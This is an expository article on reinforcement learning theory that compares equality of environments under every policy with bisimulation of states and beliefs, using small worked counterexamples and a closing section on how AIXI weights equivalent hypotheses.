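# When two environments count as the same: equality under every policy compared with bisimulation of states

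## Environments, policies and two definitions of sameness

In reinforcement learning theory, an agent and its environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation. Much of the theory concerns what an agent should do in a given environment, but a more basic question is when two environments count as the same. Engineers face this question when they replace a slow simulation with a fast one and want the agents they test to behave as before, and theorists face it when they list the environments an agent might be in and have to decide whether two entries describe the same one.

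Two definitions of sameness are widely used. Two environments are *equal under every policy* if every policy, including those that react to what the environment returns, produces the same statistics in both. *Bisimulation* is stricter and compares the environments' internal states step by step. Bisimilar environments are always equal under every policy, but the converse is false, and a game with a single coin toss is a counterexample.

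### Histories, policies and environments

A history h is the sequence of actions and observations so far, a₁o₁a₂o₂…aₘoₘ. A policy π gives the probability of each next action given the history, π(a | h). An environment μ gives the probability of each next observation given the history and the latest action, μ(o | h, a). *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) sets out the general problem in these terms, with finitely many actions and observations. Any reward the agent receives can count as part of the observation.

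*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) uses throughout the example of a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. There are two actions (ask the mother, ask the father) and two observations (banker, doctor), so there are four possible histories. In one environment, the mother always answers "banker" and the father always answers "doctor". If the child's policy is to choose a parent by tossing a coin, the histories "mother, banker" and "father, doctor" each have probability 1/2, and the other two never occur.

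Most environments of interest have some memory. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the probabilities of the next observation depend only on the latest observation and the current action. For example, suppose an agent sees a coin and can either "hold", which leaves the same face showing, or "reset", which tosses the coin again and shows each face with probability 1/2.

Now suppose the coin is hidden and the agent sees only a sensor that reports the wrong face one time in five. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, work with this machine for any error rate below one half. Suppose the agent resets the coin and the sensor reads heads. The coin then shows heads with probability 0.8, and if the agent holds, the next reading is heads with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. After a second heads reading, the coin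 shows heads with probability 0.64/0.68, about 0.94, and the next reading is heads with probability about 0.76. The latest observation is heads in both situations but the predictions differ, so it no longer predicts the next reading as well as the whole history does.

The boxed coin is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an environment whose internal states the agent does not see. Armstrong (2018), in *Counterfactual equivalence for POMDPs, and underlying deterministic environments*, specifies a POMDP by a probability distribution over the initial state, a probability for each next state given the present state and the action, and a probability for each observation given the state. He treats the reward as part of the observation. A slightly more general hidden-state model is the transducer, a machine with internal states that takes actions as input and gives observations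 as output. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, describe it by one rule, κ(o, s′ | s, a), the joint probability that a machine in state s that receives action a outputs o and moves to state s′.

The figures 0.8 and 0.94 are belief states, or rather the heads half of them. A belief state b is the probability distribution over hidden states given the history. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns b into a new belief

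b′(s′) = (1/Z) Σₛ κ(o, s′ | s, a) b(s),

where Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Z is also the probability of observing o at that point. A hidden-state model therefore always yields an environment in the plain sense, a rule from histories and actions to observation probabilities, and many different hidden-state models can yield the same one.

### Equality under every policy

Let P(h | π, μ) be the probability of history h when policy π runs in environment μ. Two environments μ and ν are equal under every policy if P(h | π, μ) = P(h | π, ν) for every policy π and every history h. Armstrong states this condition for POMDPs and explains it as meaning that an agent in either environment cannot work out which of the two it is in.

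As it stands the condition looks hopeless to check, because there are infinitely many policies. A short calculation makes it manageable. The probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of its steps in order:

P(h | π, μ) = π(a₁) · μ(o₁ | a₁) · π(a₂ | a₁o₁) · μ(o₂ | a₁o₁a₂) · …

Multiplication does not depend on order, so the policy's terms can go to the front and the environment's terms to the back:

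P(h | π, μ) = [π(a₁) · π(a₂ | a₁o₁) · …] × [μ(o₁ | a₁) · μ(o₂ | a₁o₁a₂) · …]

The probability of a history under a policy factorises into the policy's factor times the environment's factor, and this is the first numbered equation in Armstrong and colleagues' paper. For a hidden-state model, the environment's factor is a sum over all the paths the hidden state might have followed. The policy's terms contain no hidden states, so they are the same for every path and can be taken outside the sum.

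The argument assumes that the environment's rule stays the same whichever policy the agent follows. Leike calls this the dualistic model, in which the agent affects the environment only through its actions. This model describes a chess program well but fails for an environment containing a predictor that reads the agent's policy.

Following Hutter's 2005 treatment of general reinforcement learning, we write the environment's factor as μ(o₁…oₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ). The double bar distinguishes this factor from an ordinary conditional probability, which can depend on the agent's policy as well as the environment. Suppose a forecast is for rain or for dry weather, each with probability 1/2, and the agent takes an umbrella exactly when the forecast is for rain. The conditional probability that the forecast was for rain, given that the agent takes an umbrella, is 1, but the environment's factor for that forecast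 is 1/2 whatever the agent does next. In general, later actions cannot alter the distribution of earlier observations, which *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010), following Hutter, calls the chronological condition. Given that condition, a rule for each step and a table of responses to whole action sequences carry the same information, and Leike gives the formulas for converting between them.

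A fixed action sequence is a list of actions that the agent chooses in advance and carries out whatever it observes. It is also a policy, and its factor is 1 for every history that contains exactly those actions, so the probability of such a history is the environment's factor. If two environments agree on every fixed action sequence, their factors therefore agree at every history. Multiplying both by the same policy factor keeps them equal, so testing all fixed action sequences is enough to show that the environments agree under every policy. With two actions, two observations and ten steps, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 fixed sequences, compared with 2¹⁰²³ deterministic policies that can react to the observations.

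Fixed action sequences can stand in for policies that react to observations, provided the comparison covers the joint distribution of all the observations, and not just each observation or the total reward by itself. Suppose the agent in the umbrella example receives 1 if its choice suits the weather and 0 if not, and that the forecast is always right in one environment and noise in the other. An agent that always takes the umbrella earns 1/2 on average in both, while an agent that follows the forecast earns 1 in the first and 1/2 in the second. Average earnings under fixed sequences therefore miss the difference between the environments. The joint distribution reveals it, because when the agent always takes the umbrella, a forecast of rain followed by a reward of 1 has probability 1/2 in the first environment and 1/4 in the second.

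The second fact is that one policy can be enough, provided that it gives every action positive probability at every history. Its factor is then never zero, so dividing the history's probability by it leaves the environment's factor:

μ(o₁…oₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) = P(h | π, μ) / [π(a₁) · π(a₂ | a₁o₁) · …]

If two environments give the same distribution over histories under one policy that can take any action at every step, they give the same distribution under every policy. Baltieri and colleagues divide out the policy's action probabilities one step at a time. This too works only for actions the policy sometimes takes, because its data don't show how the environment would respond to the others. The result also assumes that the exact distribution is known, not just a finite sample from it. An agent that chooses between two actions by flipping a fair coin takes any particular sequence of twenty actions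 about once in a million attempts, and it must start afresh for each attempt.

### Bisimulation

For bisimulation the object of study is a hidden-state model, because without states there is nothing to compare. Sort the states into groups, and write κ(o, C | s, a) for the total probability that the machine, in state s and given action a, outputs o and moves to some state in group C. The grouping is a bisimulation if, for any two states s and t in the same group,

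κ(o, C | s, a) = κ(o, C | t, a) for every action a, every output o and every group C.

Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation puts them in one group. Larsen and Skou's definition for labelled Markov chains, as *On Coinductive Equivalences for Higher-Order Probabilistic Functional Programs (Long Version)* (2013) presents it, has the same form: for each label, states in a group have equal probability of entering each group. There is always a largest bisimulation, so bisimilarity does not depend on which grouping one chooses. To compare two machines instead of two states of one machine, one treats them as two parts of a single machine and compares their starting states. Moroni and Sánchez Terraf (2024), in *A classification of bisimilarities for general Markov decision processes*, distinguish these "internal" and "external" comparisons. They warn that over continuous state spaces, whether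 two states count as bisimilar can depend on the larger process into which they are inserted, though this problem does not arise for finite machines.

The condition must apply to the output and the next group jointly. Rosas and colleagues' definition of bisimulation instead uses two separate equalities, one for the output and one for the next group, and these are too weak even together. Suppose that state C always outputs 0, state D always outputs 1, and each stays put forever. State s outputs 0 and moves to C, or outputs 1 and moves to D, with probability 1/2 each. State t outputs 0 and moves to D, or outputs 1 and moves to C, with probability 1/2 each. Then s and t have the same output probabilities and the same next-state probabilities. But s always repeats its first symbol and t never does, so anyone who watches for two steps can tell them apart. Rosas and colleagues' definition of a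 reduction between machines does make the next state depend on the output, which rules this case out.

With the joint form, bisimilar states are equal under every policy. It is enough, by the fact about fixed action sequences, to show that bisimilar states s and t give any output sequence the same probability for any list of actions. For one step, this follows from summing the defining equality over all groups. For a longer sequence, we can assume by induction that all states in a group C give the remaining outputs the same probability. The probability from s is then the sum, over groups C, of κ(o₁, C | s, a₁) times that shared probability. The weights κ are the same for t, so the sums are equal.

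### The guessing game

The converse, that states equal under every policy are bisimilar, is false. Two machines, E for early and L for late, form a counterexample.

The agent first waits and observes a blank in both machines. During this step, E tosses a fair coin out of the agent's sight and moves to state H if it lands heads or state T if it lands tails. L moves to its only middle state, N, without tossing a coin. The agent then guesses heads or tails. E compares the guess with the earlier toss, while L tosses its coin now and compares the guess with the result. The agent observes 1 if the guess was right and 0 if it was wrong, receives that number as its reward, and the game ends.

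The agent can base its guess only on the wait and the blank, so its policy is determined by one number q, the probability that it guesses heads.

| History | Probability in E | Probability in L |
|---|---|---|
| wait, blank, heads, 1 | ½·q·1 + ½·q·0 = q/2 | q·½ = q/2 |
| wait, blank, heads, 0 | ½·q·0 + ½·q·1 = q/2 | q·½ = q/2 |
| wait, blank, tails, 1 | ½·(1−q)·0 + ½·(1−q)·1 = (1−q)/2 | (1−q)·½ = (1−q)/2 |
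| wait, blank, tails, 0 | ½·(1−q)·1 + ½·(1−q)·0 = (1−q)/2 | (1−q)·½ = (1−q)/2 |

The two columns agree for every q, so the starting states of E and L are equal under every policy. Every policy based on the history has an expected pay of q/2 + (1−q)/2 = 1/2 in both machines.

E and L are not bisimilar. When the action "guess heads" is taken in the middle states, H outputs 1 with certainty, T outputs 0 with certainty, and N outputs 1 with probability 1/2, so no two of these states can share a group. From its start, E moves to the group of H or the group of T, each with probability 1/2, while L moves to the group of N with probability 1. The starting states have different probabilities of entering the group of N, so they cannot share a group either.

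Suppose an agent can read the machine's state before it guesses. In E it guesses heads in H and tails in T, and earns 1 every time. In L it reads N, which it already knew, and earns 1/2 on average. The factorisation fails for this agent in E. The probability of the first history in the table becomes ½·q_H·1 + ½·q_T·0, where q_H and q_T are the guessing probabilities in H and T, so the policy's terms can no longer be factored out of the sum over hidden states.

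One can fairly object that if this agent reads the state, then the state is one of its observations, and with the state included, E and L are no longer equal under every policy. On this view, equality under every policy misses nothing, because it is always defined relative to a particular set of observations. Bisimulation of hidden states tests whether the environments would still count as the same if those states were observed. A defender of bisimulation can answer that nobody knows in advance what an agent will be able to observe, and that a standard is safer if its verdict still holds after a sensor is added. Both arguments have merit, and which is stronger depends on the agent and its purpose.

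The disagreement also shrinks if one compares belief states instead of hidden states. After the blank, an agent in E believes H and T are equally likely, and an agent in L is certain of N. Any guess wins with probability 1/2 from either belief, so a bisimulation of belief states can group the two together. Sorting histories into causal states, classes that give the same predictions for all future action sequences, can do the same. Armstrong builds examples in the same way, by moving a random event from an environment's transitions into the hidden initial state, and no single agent can notice the change.

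### Where the definitions came from, and a question about goals

Park and Milner developed bisimulation in automata and process theory around 1980 to compare concurrent programs. Larsen and Skou extended it to probabilistic systems in 1991, and Givan, Dean and Greig extended it to MDPs in 2003 (Castro, Kastner and colleagues, 2023, *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes*). Equality under every policy grew out of general reinforcement learning, where Hutter described an environment entirely by its responses to actions. Two hidden mechanisms with the same responses are therefore the same environment by definition.

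For the large class of goals that assign a number U(h) to each complete history h, an agent needs only the looser standard, equality under every policy. The expected value of a policy π in an environment μ is the sum of P(h | π, μ) · U(h) over all complete histories. If two environments are equal under every policy, each policy has the same expected value in both. Policies therefore have the same ranking in both environments, even if the coin falls early in one and late in the other.

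A goal can depend on more than the history, however. In one version of the example of the child with one question to ask, the parents are sure to agree, on banker or on doctor with probability 1/2 each. In another, each parent's answer is decided by an independent coin toss before the child asks. Whichever parent the child asks, the answer is "banker" with probability 1/2 in both versions, so the two are equal under every policy. With the values that Armstrong and colleagues use, 10 for a banker's career and 1 for a doctor's, the expected result is always 5.5. Yet they classify the two versions differently. When the parents agree, the child discovers a fact that it had no power over. When the parents may disagree, the child's choice of whom to ask sometimes decides the career, and Armstrong and colleagues count the learning process as open to influence. The difference lies in what the other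 parent would have answered, which is not recorded in any history the child could live through.

That difference matters to someone who wants the child to find out its vocation rather than pick it by picking a parent, but not to someone who cares only about the salary. So which differences between environments can matter to an agent with a goal?

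## Three small decision processes that separate the two standards

Bisimulation is not always the stricter standard, although the guessing game suggests it is. In *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Castro, Panangaden and Precup (2009) compared bisimulation with *trajectory equivalence*, which is equality under every fixed action sequence. They found that the ranking depends on what a trajectory contains and on whether one compares states or beliefs. Their counterexamples are three machines with ten states or fewer and a single action, small enough to check by hand.

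### Trajectories that include state names

In an MDP whose state is fully visible, taking action a in state s gives reward r with probability R(s, a)(r) and leads to state s′ with probability P(s, a)(s′). The reward and the next state are independent given the state and action, so bisimulation can use one condition for the reward distribution and another for the probability of entering each group of states.

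A trajectory from s is the list r₁s₁r₂s₂… of rewards received and states entered. Two states are trajectory equivalent if, under every fixed action sequence, each finite trajectory has the same probability from both. Trajectory equivalence implies bisimilarity (Theorem 2.6), and the proof needs only one-step trajectories. The probability of receiving r and entering s′ is R(s, a)(r) · P(s, a)(s′). Summing over s′ gives the reward distribution and summing over r gives the transition probabilities, so trajectory-equivalent states agree on both. Since they lead to each individual state with the same probability, they also lead to each group of states with the same probability.

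The converse fails in a machine with four states, s, s′, t and t′. From s the machine moves to t or t′ with probability 1/2 each, and from s′ it always moves to t′. Once in t or t′, it stays there. Every step gives a reward of 1, so the largest bisimulation puts all four states in one group. But the one-step trajectory "reward 1, state t" has probability 1/2 from s and 0 from s′, so s and s′ are not trajectory equivalent.

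This version of trajectory equivalence merges two states only if they have the same reward and the same probability of moving to each next state, because everything after the first step depends on the state entered. Castro and colleagues regard that as a defect in a tool for shrinking an MDP. Two disconnected copies of one machine would count as different merely because their states were numbered differently.

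### Trajectories that include only groups

They fix this by replacing each state's name in the trajectory with the name of its group. For any partition Ψ of the states, two states are Ψ-trajectory equivalent if they are in the same group of Ψ and, under every fixed action sequence, each sequence of rewards and groups has the same probability from either state. A natural starting partition puts states in the same group when they have the same reward distribution for every action. These groups are the reward classes.

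Bisimilar states always pass this test (Theorem 3.5). They have the same rewards, so each reward class is a union of whole bisimulation groups. The probability of entering a reward class is therefore the sum of the probabilities of entering its groups, which are equal for bisimilar states. The rest of the proof is the same induction as for transducers.

Now it is the other direction that fails (Theorem 3.2). The counterexample has nine states.

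| State | Reward on leaving | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| s | 0 | t₁ or t₂, probability ½ each |
| s′ | 0 | t′ |
| t₁ | 1 | u₁ |
| t₂ | 1 | u₂ |
| t′ | 1 | u₁′ or u₂′, probability ½ each |
| u₁, u₁′ | 1 | stays put |
| u₂, u₂′ | 2 | stays put |

The reward classes are c₀ = {s, s′}, c₁ = {t₁, t₂, t′, u₁, u₁′} and c₂ = {u₂, u₂′}. From either start, the rewards are 0, 1, 1, 1, … with probability 1/2 and 0, 1, 2, 2, … with probability 1/2. The classes entered are c₁, c₁, c₁, … in the first case and c₁, c₂, c₂, … in the second. (The published proof has the machine entering c₁ at the second step in both cases, but by then it may already be in u₂ or u₂′. This slip does not affect the result.) So s and s′ give the same trajectories of rewards and reward classes.

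The starting states s and s′ are not bisimilar. Since u₁ gives reward 1 forever and u₂ gives reward 2 forever, they belong to different groups. The machine always moves from t₁ to the group of u₁ and from t₂ to the group of u₂, but from t′ it moves to each with probability 1/2. So no two of t₁, t₂ and t′ can share a group. The machine can reach the groups of t₁ and t₂ from s but only the group of t′ from s′, so s and s′ cannot share a group. As in the guessing game, the two starting states differ only in when chance decides the outcome.

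### Bisimulation as a fixed point

Trajectories of state groups separate more states when the groups are finer. Castro and colleagues define an operator Γ that takes a partition Ψ and returns a finer one, in which two states stay in the same group only if they have the same rewards and are Ψ-trajectory equivalent. Applying Γ repeatedly, starting from the reward classes, leads to bisimulation.

In the nine-state machine, this takes two rounds. In round one, c₁ splits because t₁, u₁ and u₁′ never lead out of c₁, t₂ leads to c₂ at once, and t′ leads to c₂ with probability 1/2. The groups are now {s, s′}, {t₁, u₁, u₁′}, {t₂}, {t′} and {u₂, u₂′}. In round two, s and s′ separate because s leads to {t₁, u₁, u₁′} or {t₂} with probability 1/2 each, while s′ always leads to {t′}. Another round changes nothing, so these six groups are the bisimulation classes.

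When Γ leaves a partition unchanged, grouped states have the same rewards and the same probability for every sequence of groups. Sequences of length one give the probability of entering each group, so the partition meets the definition of a bisimulation, and states that are still together are bisimilar (Theorem 3.7). Conversely, Γ never separates bisimilar states, because the argument for reward classes applies again at every round. No fixed number of rounds is enough for all machines. The counterexamples for n rounds grow linearly in height and exponentially in width with n. For any finite machine the process must stop, because every round that changes the partition adds a group and there cannot be more groups than states.

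The last part of that proof uses only one-step trajectories, so an operator that looked one step ahead would end at the same partition. Using longer trajectories can produce that partition in fewer rounds. Suppose a corridor has twenty rooms, each leading to the next, and the agent stays in the last room once it gets there, receiving 1 per step in that room and 0 elsewhere. One-step refinement splits off one more room per round, so it needs eighteen rounds. Γ needs one, because the time until the first reward is different for each starting room.

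Castro and colleagues also hoped to estimate the trajectory probabilities from samples, without a model of the machine. This requires restarting the machine in a chosen state and seeing which group it is in at every step, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible elsewhere. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) relies on the fixed point in proving that causal states form a bisimulation.

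### Beliefs instead of states

An agent that cannot see the state has to act on its belief state, so Castro and colleagues also compare beliefs. A trajectory now lists only rewards and observations. Two beliefs are trajectory equivalent if, for every fixed action sequence, each trajectory has the same probability from either belief.

Checking a few of the infinitely many lists is enough. Given the actions, the probability of a list from belief b is Σₛ b(s) · P(list | s, actions), which is linear in b. With n hidden states, at most n of these functions are linearly independent, and all the others are linear combinations of them. Two beliefs in the same model that agree on these n or fewer predictions therefore agree on every trajectory. Littman, Sutton and Singh (2002) showed in *Predictive Representations of State* that a system's state can consist entirely of such predictions and needs no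 more of them than its smallest POMDP has states.

Bisimulation of beliefs has two candidate definitions. Write τ(b, a, o) for the belief that follows b after action a and observation o. Both definitions require bisimilar beliefs b and c to have the same reward distribution and the same observation distribution for every action. *Strong belief bisimulation* also requires τ(b, a, o) and τ(c, a, o) to be bisimilar for every action and observation. *Weak belief bisimulation* requires only that, for every action, b and c have the same total probability, summed over observations, of moving to each group of bisimilar beliefs.

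Castro and colleagues prove that the strong version coincides with trajectory equivalence, with one caveat about rewards discussed below. The weak version is looser, as we can see in a ten-state machine. Every step gives the same reward, and the machine displays a colour when it enters each state.

| Start | Middle state, probability ½ each | Colour shown | Final state | Colour shown from then on |
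|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | t₁ | red | u₁ | green |
| s | t₂ | blue | u₂ | yellow |
| s′ | t₁′ | blue | u₁′ | green |
| s′ | t₂′ | red | u₂′ | yellow |

Suppose one agent is certain it starts in s and another is certain it starts in s′. Each sees red or blue next with equal probability. Once the machine is in t₁ or t₁′, it has already shown that state's colour and will show only green from then on, so the belief that is certain of t₁ and the belief that is certain of t₁′ can go in the same group. The same is true of t₂ and t₂′, which both lead to yellow. From either start, the agent's belief enters each group with probability 1/2, so the two starting beliefs are weakly bisimilar. But the sequence "red, green" has probability 1/2 from s and 0 from s′.

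Each colour has the same probability from s as from s′, and so does each group of next beliefs, but the weak definition allows the same colour to lead to different groups. The strong definition rules this out by comparing the next beliefs separately for each observation. After red, the agent that started in s expects green and the agent that started in s′ expects yellow, so the two states fail the comparison.

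Strong belief bisimulation is no stricter than trajectory equivalence because Bayes' rule allows only one next belief for a given action and observation. Castro and colleagues point out that trace equivalence and bisimulation are known to be identical for deterministic automata. In the nine-state machine, an agent that starts in s and receives the reward 0 considers t₁ and t₂ equally likely, while an agent that starts in s′ is certain of t′. Both expect a reward of 1 and then, with equal probability, an endless run of 1s or of 2s. Their beliefs are bisimilar, although t′ is bisimilar to neither t₁ nor t₂.

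*A coalgebraic perspective on predictive processing* (2025) deals with the same choices in the theory that a brain maintains a model to predict its sensory input. It rejects bisimulation of hidden states as too strict, since a useful model need not copy the mechanism of the world. It then tries belief processes with the observations averaged out and finds that they are all equivalent. With no output left to match, all beliefs can be put into a single group, and every belief moves to a belief in that group with probability 1.

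The paper settles on a third standard, which carries a distribution over hidden states forward in time without updating it on observations, and requires the same observation probabilities at every step. It treats systems that meet this standard as observationally indistinguishable. That seems too weak, because the standard compares each step separately and ignores correlations between steps. It would not separate the two starts of the colour machine either, because from both starts red and blue are equally likely at one step, and green and yellow at the next. But an agent that bets on green after red and on yellow after blue always wins from s and always loses from s′.

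### A step that treats reward and observation as independent

The caveat about rewards concerns Lemma 4.4, that trajectory-equivalent beliefs stay trajectory equivalent after any action and observation. In the proof, the probability of receiving r, observing o and then continuing with trajectory α is

P(r | b, a) · P(o | b, a) · P(α | τ(b, a, o)).

This formula treats the reward and the observation as independent given the belief, and it leaves the reward out of the belief update. The two are independent in a single known state, but when a belief covers several states, the reward can be evidence about which one the agent is in. Suppose an agent in the nine-state machine observes only a blank at every step and considers u₁ and u₂ equally likely. The blank never changes the belief, so the formula gives the rewards "1, then 2" a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The true probability is 0, because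 u₁ always gives a reward of 1 and u₂ always gives a reward of 2.

The lemma is still true. Summing the correct probabilities over the first reward gives P(o | b, a) · P(α | τ(b, a, o)), regardless of how the reward and the observation are correlated. Trajectory-equivalent beliefs agree on this product and on its first factor, so they agree on the second factor.

Theorem 4.9, that strongly bisimilar beliefs are trajectory equivalent, has a counterexample. Let b be an even mixture of two hidden states, one of which pays 1 and leads to x while the other pays 0 and leads to y. Let c be an even mixture of two other hidden states, one of which pays 1 and leads to y while the other pays 0 and leads to x. The agent observes whether it has reached x or y, and both are dead ends. Beliefs b and c have the same reward distribution and the same observation distribution, and each observation leads to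 the same next belief from both. They are therefore strongly bisimilar by the definition, but they are not trajectory equivalent, because "reward 1, x" has probability 1/2 from b and 0 from c.

Counting the reward as part of the observation removes the problem. In the talk *On Prediction and Planning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with Large Observation Sets*, Castro (2011) adopted this convention for his later definitions. If o stands for everything the agent receives at one step, and the belief update uses all of it, then by the chain rule the probability of o followed by α is P(o | b, a) · P(α | τ(b, a, o)). This requires no independence assumption, and strong belief bisimulation and trajectory equivalence coincide.

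### Policies that read the state

Fixed action sequences are unusual in MDPs, where an agent normally looks at the state before it acts. Castro and colleagues conjectured that a very similar analysis would work for policies that look at the state, and left this for future work. The claims below about their conjecture are inferred from the factorisation of history probabilities and are not a theorem of theirs.

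If the policy depends only on the trajectory, the earlier factorisation still applies and the conjecture holds. The policy may read state names if they are in the trajectory. The trajectory does not include the starting state's name, so the policy must take the same first action from both starts. Castro similarly admits only policies that choose the same action in the two beliefs being compared.

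If the policy depends on something that the trajectory leaves out, the conjecture fails. Castro gives an example that resembles the guessing game with a biased coin. From s, the machine moves to one of two middle states with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. Action a leads to a reward of 1 at every later step from the likelier state, and action b does the same from the other. The wrong action leads to 0 forever. From t, the machine always moves to a single middle state, where a succeeds with probability 0.6 and b with probability 0.4. Every fixed action sequence gives the same reward probabilities from s as from t, but an agent that can see the middle state can always succeed from s. If each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, the best achievable value is γ/(1 − γ) from s and 0.6γ/(1 − γ) from t. When γ is 0.9, these values are 9 and 5.4.

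Castro uses D for the parts of the observation that the agent's beliefs draw on, and I for the parts that interest the person making the comparison and so appear in the trajectory. In his diagnosis, comparing trajectories becomes unreliable when D contains something that is not in I. He advises keeping D within I in most situations, and notes that bisimulation remains robust even when D is not within I.

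Trajectory equivalence still differs from bisimulation when policies can read the state. The nine-state machine has only one action, so every policy yields the same rewards from s and s′, but the two are not bisimilar. Bisimilar states can also produce different rewards under a single state-reading policy. If t and t′ in the four-state machine each have two actions, one with reward 1 and one with reward 0, a policy can choose the first in t and the second in t′. After the first step, the agent receives 1 per step with probability 1/2 if it started in s and nothing if it started in s′. The states are still bisimilar, and the rewards differ only because the policy chooses actions by state name.

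A fairer test is whether each policy from one start has *some* counterpart from the other that produces the same outputs. Bisimilar starts pass because the counterpart can base its actions on the group and average over the names within it. Fijalkow, Kiefer and Shirmohammadi (2015) proved in *Trace Refinement in Labelled Markov Decision Processes* that no algorithm can decide this test in general for controllers that see both states and outputs, even when the machine to be imitated offers no choices.

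Their proof starts from a probabilistic automaton, a machine that reads a word w and accepts it with some probability p(w). Fijalkow and colleagues build a decision process that emits random letters while it runs the automaton on them, and at a random moment switches to emitting c or d forever. The controller can choose between c and d if the automaton is in an accepting state, and otherwise has to emit d. The machine it has to imitate switches to c exactly half the time. To match that machine after the word w, the controller must choose c in accepting states with probability 1/(2p(w)), which is possible only if p(w) is at least 1/2. A controller that matches after every word therefore exists exactly when p(w) is at least 1/2 for every word, and no algorithm can decide whether that is true.

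When neither machine offers choices, the test reduces to comparing output probabilities, which can be done in polynomial time with linear algebra. For agents that may read the state, bisimulation is useful when we can't answer the exact question, because it is a sufficient condition that we can check on any finite machine by repeated refinement.

So neither standard is always stricter than the other. Between states, trajectory equivalence is stricter than bisimulation if trajectories include names and looser if they include only reward classes. Between beliefs, it coincides with the strong version of bisimulation and is stricter than the weak version. What the trajectory includes also limits the goals for which merging is safe. Nixon (2026), in *Canonical Abstractions via Agent-Bounded Indistinguishability*, merges histories that no controller in a chosen finite-memory family can distinguish.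 If the controllers keep track of time, the merged histories are sufficient for decisions about any goal that they can access and that depends only on actions and observations. For rewards that depend on the hidden state, Nixon only bounds the error.

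## AIXI, whose hypotheses are rules for responding to actions

AIXI is an idealised agent that learns to act in an unknown environment. Each of its hypotheses is an environment defined only as a rule for responding to actions, without hidden states. AIXI therefore treats two mechanisms that are equal under every policy as a single hypothesis, even if they are not bisimilar.

Hutter's *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) built AIXI from decision theory, which covers what a rational agent should do when it knows the probabilities, and Solomonoff's theory of induction, which covers how to predict a sequence when the probabilities are unknown. No program can compute AIXI exactly, so theorists use it as a standard for other agents. *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, Quarel and Catt, 2024) is a 500-page textbook on the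 theory.

### The mixture and the choice of action

At each step AIXI takes an action a and receives a percept e, which is an observation together with a reward r. As before, ν(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) is the environment's factor in the probability of a history. AIXI doesn't know which environment it is in, so it averages these factors over all the environments ν in its class:

ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) = Σ_ν w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ), with w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν)).

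K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies ν, so each extra bit halves the prior weight. The class contains every environment whose probabilities some program can approximate from below. After a history h, Bayes' rule gives the new weights:

w(ν | h) = w(ν) · ν(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) / ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ).

To choose an action, AIXI works out the best total reward it can expect. Let γₜ be the discount on rewards at step t, where the discounts have a finite sum. The best value after history h, with step t about to begin, is

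V(h) = maxₐ Σₑ ξ(e | h, a) · [γₜ r + V(hae)],

and AIXI takes an action that attains the maximum. Only percepts and actions enter this formula, so it has no place for a goal about things the agent never perceives.

Actions are written to the right of the double bar because AIXI's hypotheses do not predict them. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares these hypotheses with predictors of the whole sequence, including actions. Keeping only the percept probabilities of such a predictor yields an environment in AIXI's sense. But in a mixture of whole-sequence predictors, the agent's own choices would also affect the weights. If two predictors had identical responses to actions, one could still gain weight over the other by better predicting what the agent would do. This cannot happen in AIXI's mixture, because its hypotheses assign no probabilities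 to actions.

### Two programs for the guessing game

The mixture can also be written as a sum over programs. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* credits Wood and colleagues (2011) with showing that the two forms are equivalent. In the program form, ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) is the sum of 2^(−length of p) over all programs p that print percepts beginning with e₁…eₘ when a universal machine runs them on the actions a₁…aₘ. Many programs may respond to actions in the same way, and each contributes its own weight.

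If programs p and q both specify ν, their joint contribution to the mixture is w(p)·ν + w(q)·ν = [w(p) + w(q)]·ν. Their weights add. Bayes' rule multiplies both weights by the same number after every history, so the ratio between them never changes. And because the expected reward of a policy π is an average over hypotheses,

V(π, ξ | h) = Σ_ν w(ν | h) · V(π, ν | h),

moving weight from p to q leaves the expected reward of every policy as it was.

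We can illustrate this with the guessing game from the first section. Machine E tosses its coin before the agent guesses, and machine L tosses it afterwards. Suppose the game runs for many rounds with a fresh toss in each, and add a third program R, a rigged game in which "heads" always wins. If E takes 10 bits to specify and L and R take 11 bits each, their prior weights are 1/1024, 1/2048 and 1/2048. If we ignore all other programs and scale the weights to add up to 1, they change as follows.

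| History | E | L | R | Expected reward for guessing heads next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/8 |
| One win with heads | 2/5 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 7/10 |
| Two wins with heads | 2/7 | 1/7 | 4/7 | 11/14 |
| One loss with heads | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/2 |

Evidence moves weight between the fair game and the rigged one, but E always has twice the weight of L. If L's weight were added to E's at the start, the last column would be the same.

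Deleting L, unlike merging it with E, changes the value of guessing heads. Without L's weight, E starts at 2/3 and R at 1/3, so guessing heads is worth 2/3 instead of 5/8. Suppose all the programs also give a reward of 0.65 to an agent that declines to guess, and that only one round remains. The agent should decline if L is on the list and guess heads if L has been deleted as a duplicate. Similarly, a theorist who gave every *distinct* hypothesis equal weight would first have to decide whether E and L are distinct. Guessing heads would be worth 2/3 if they counted as two hypotheses and 3/4 if they counted as one. This question doesn't arise for AIXI because its weights come from programs, and the sum over programs is the same however one groups them.

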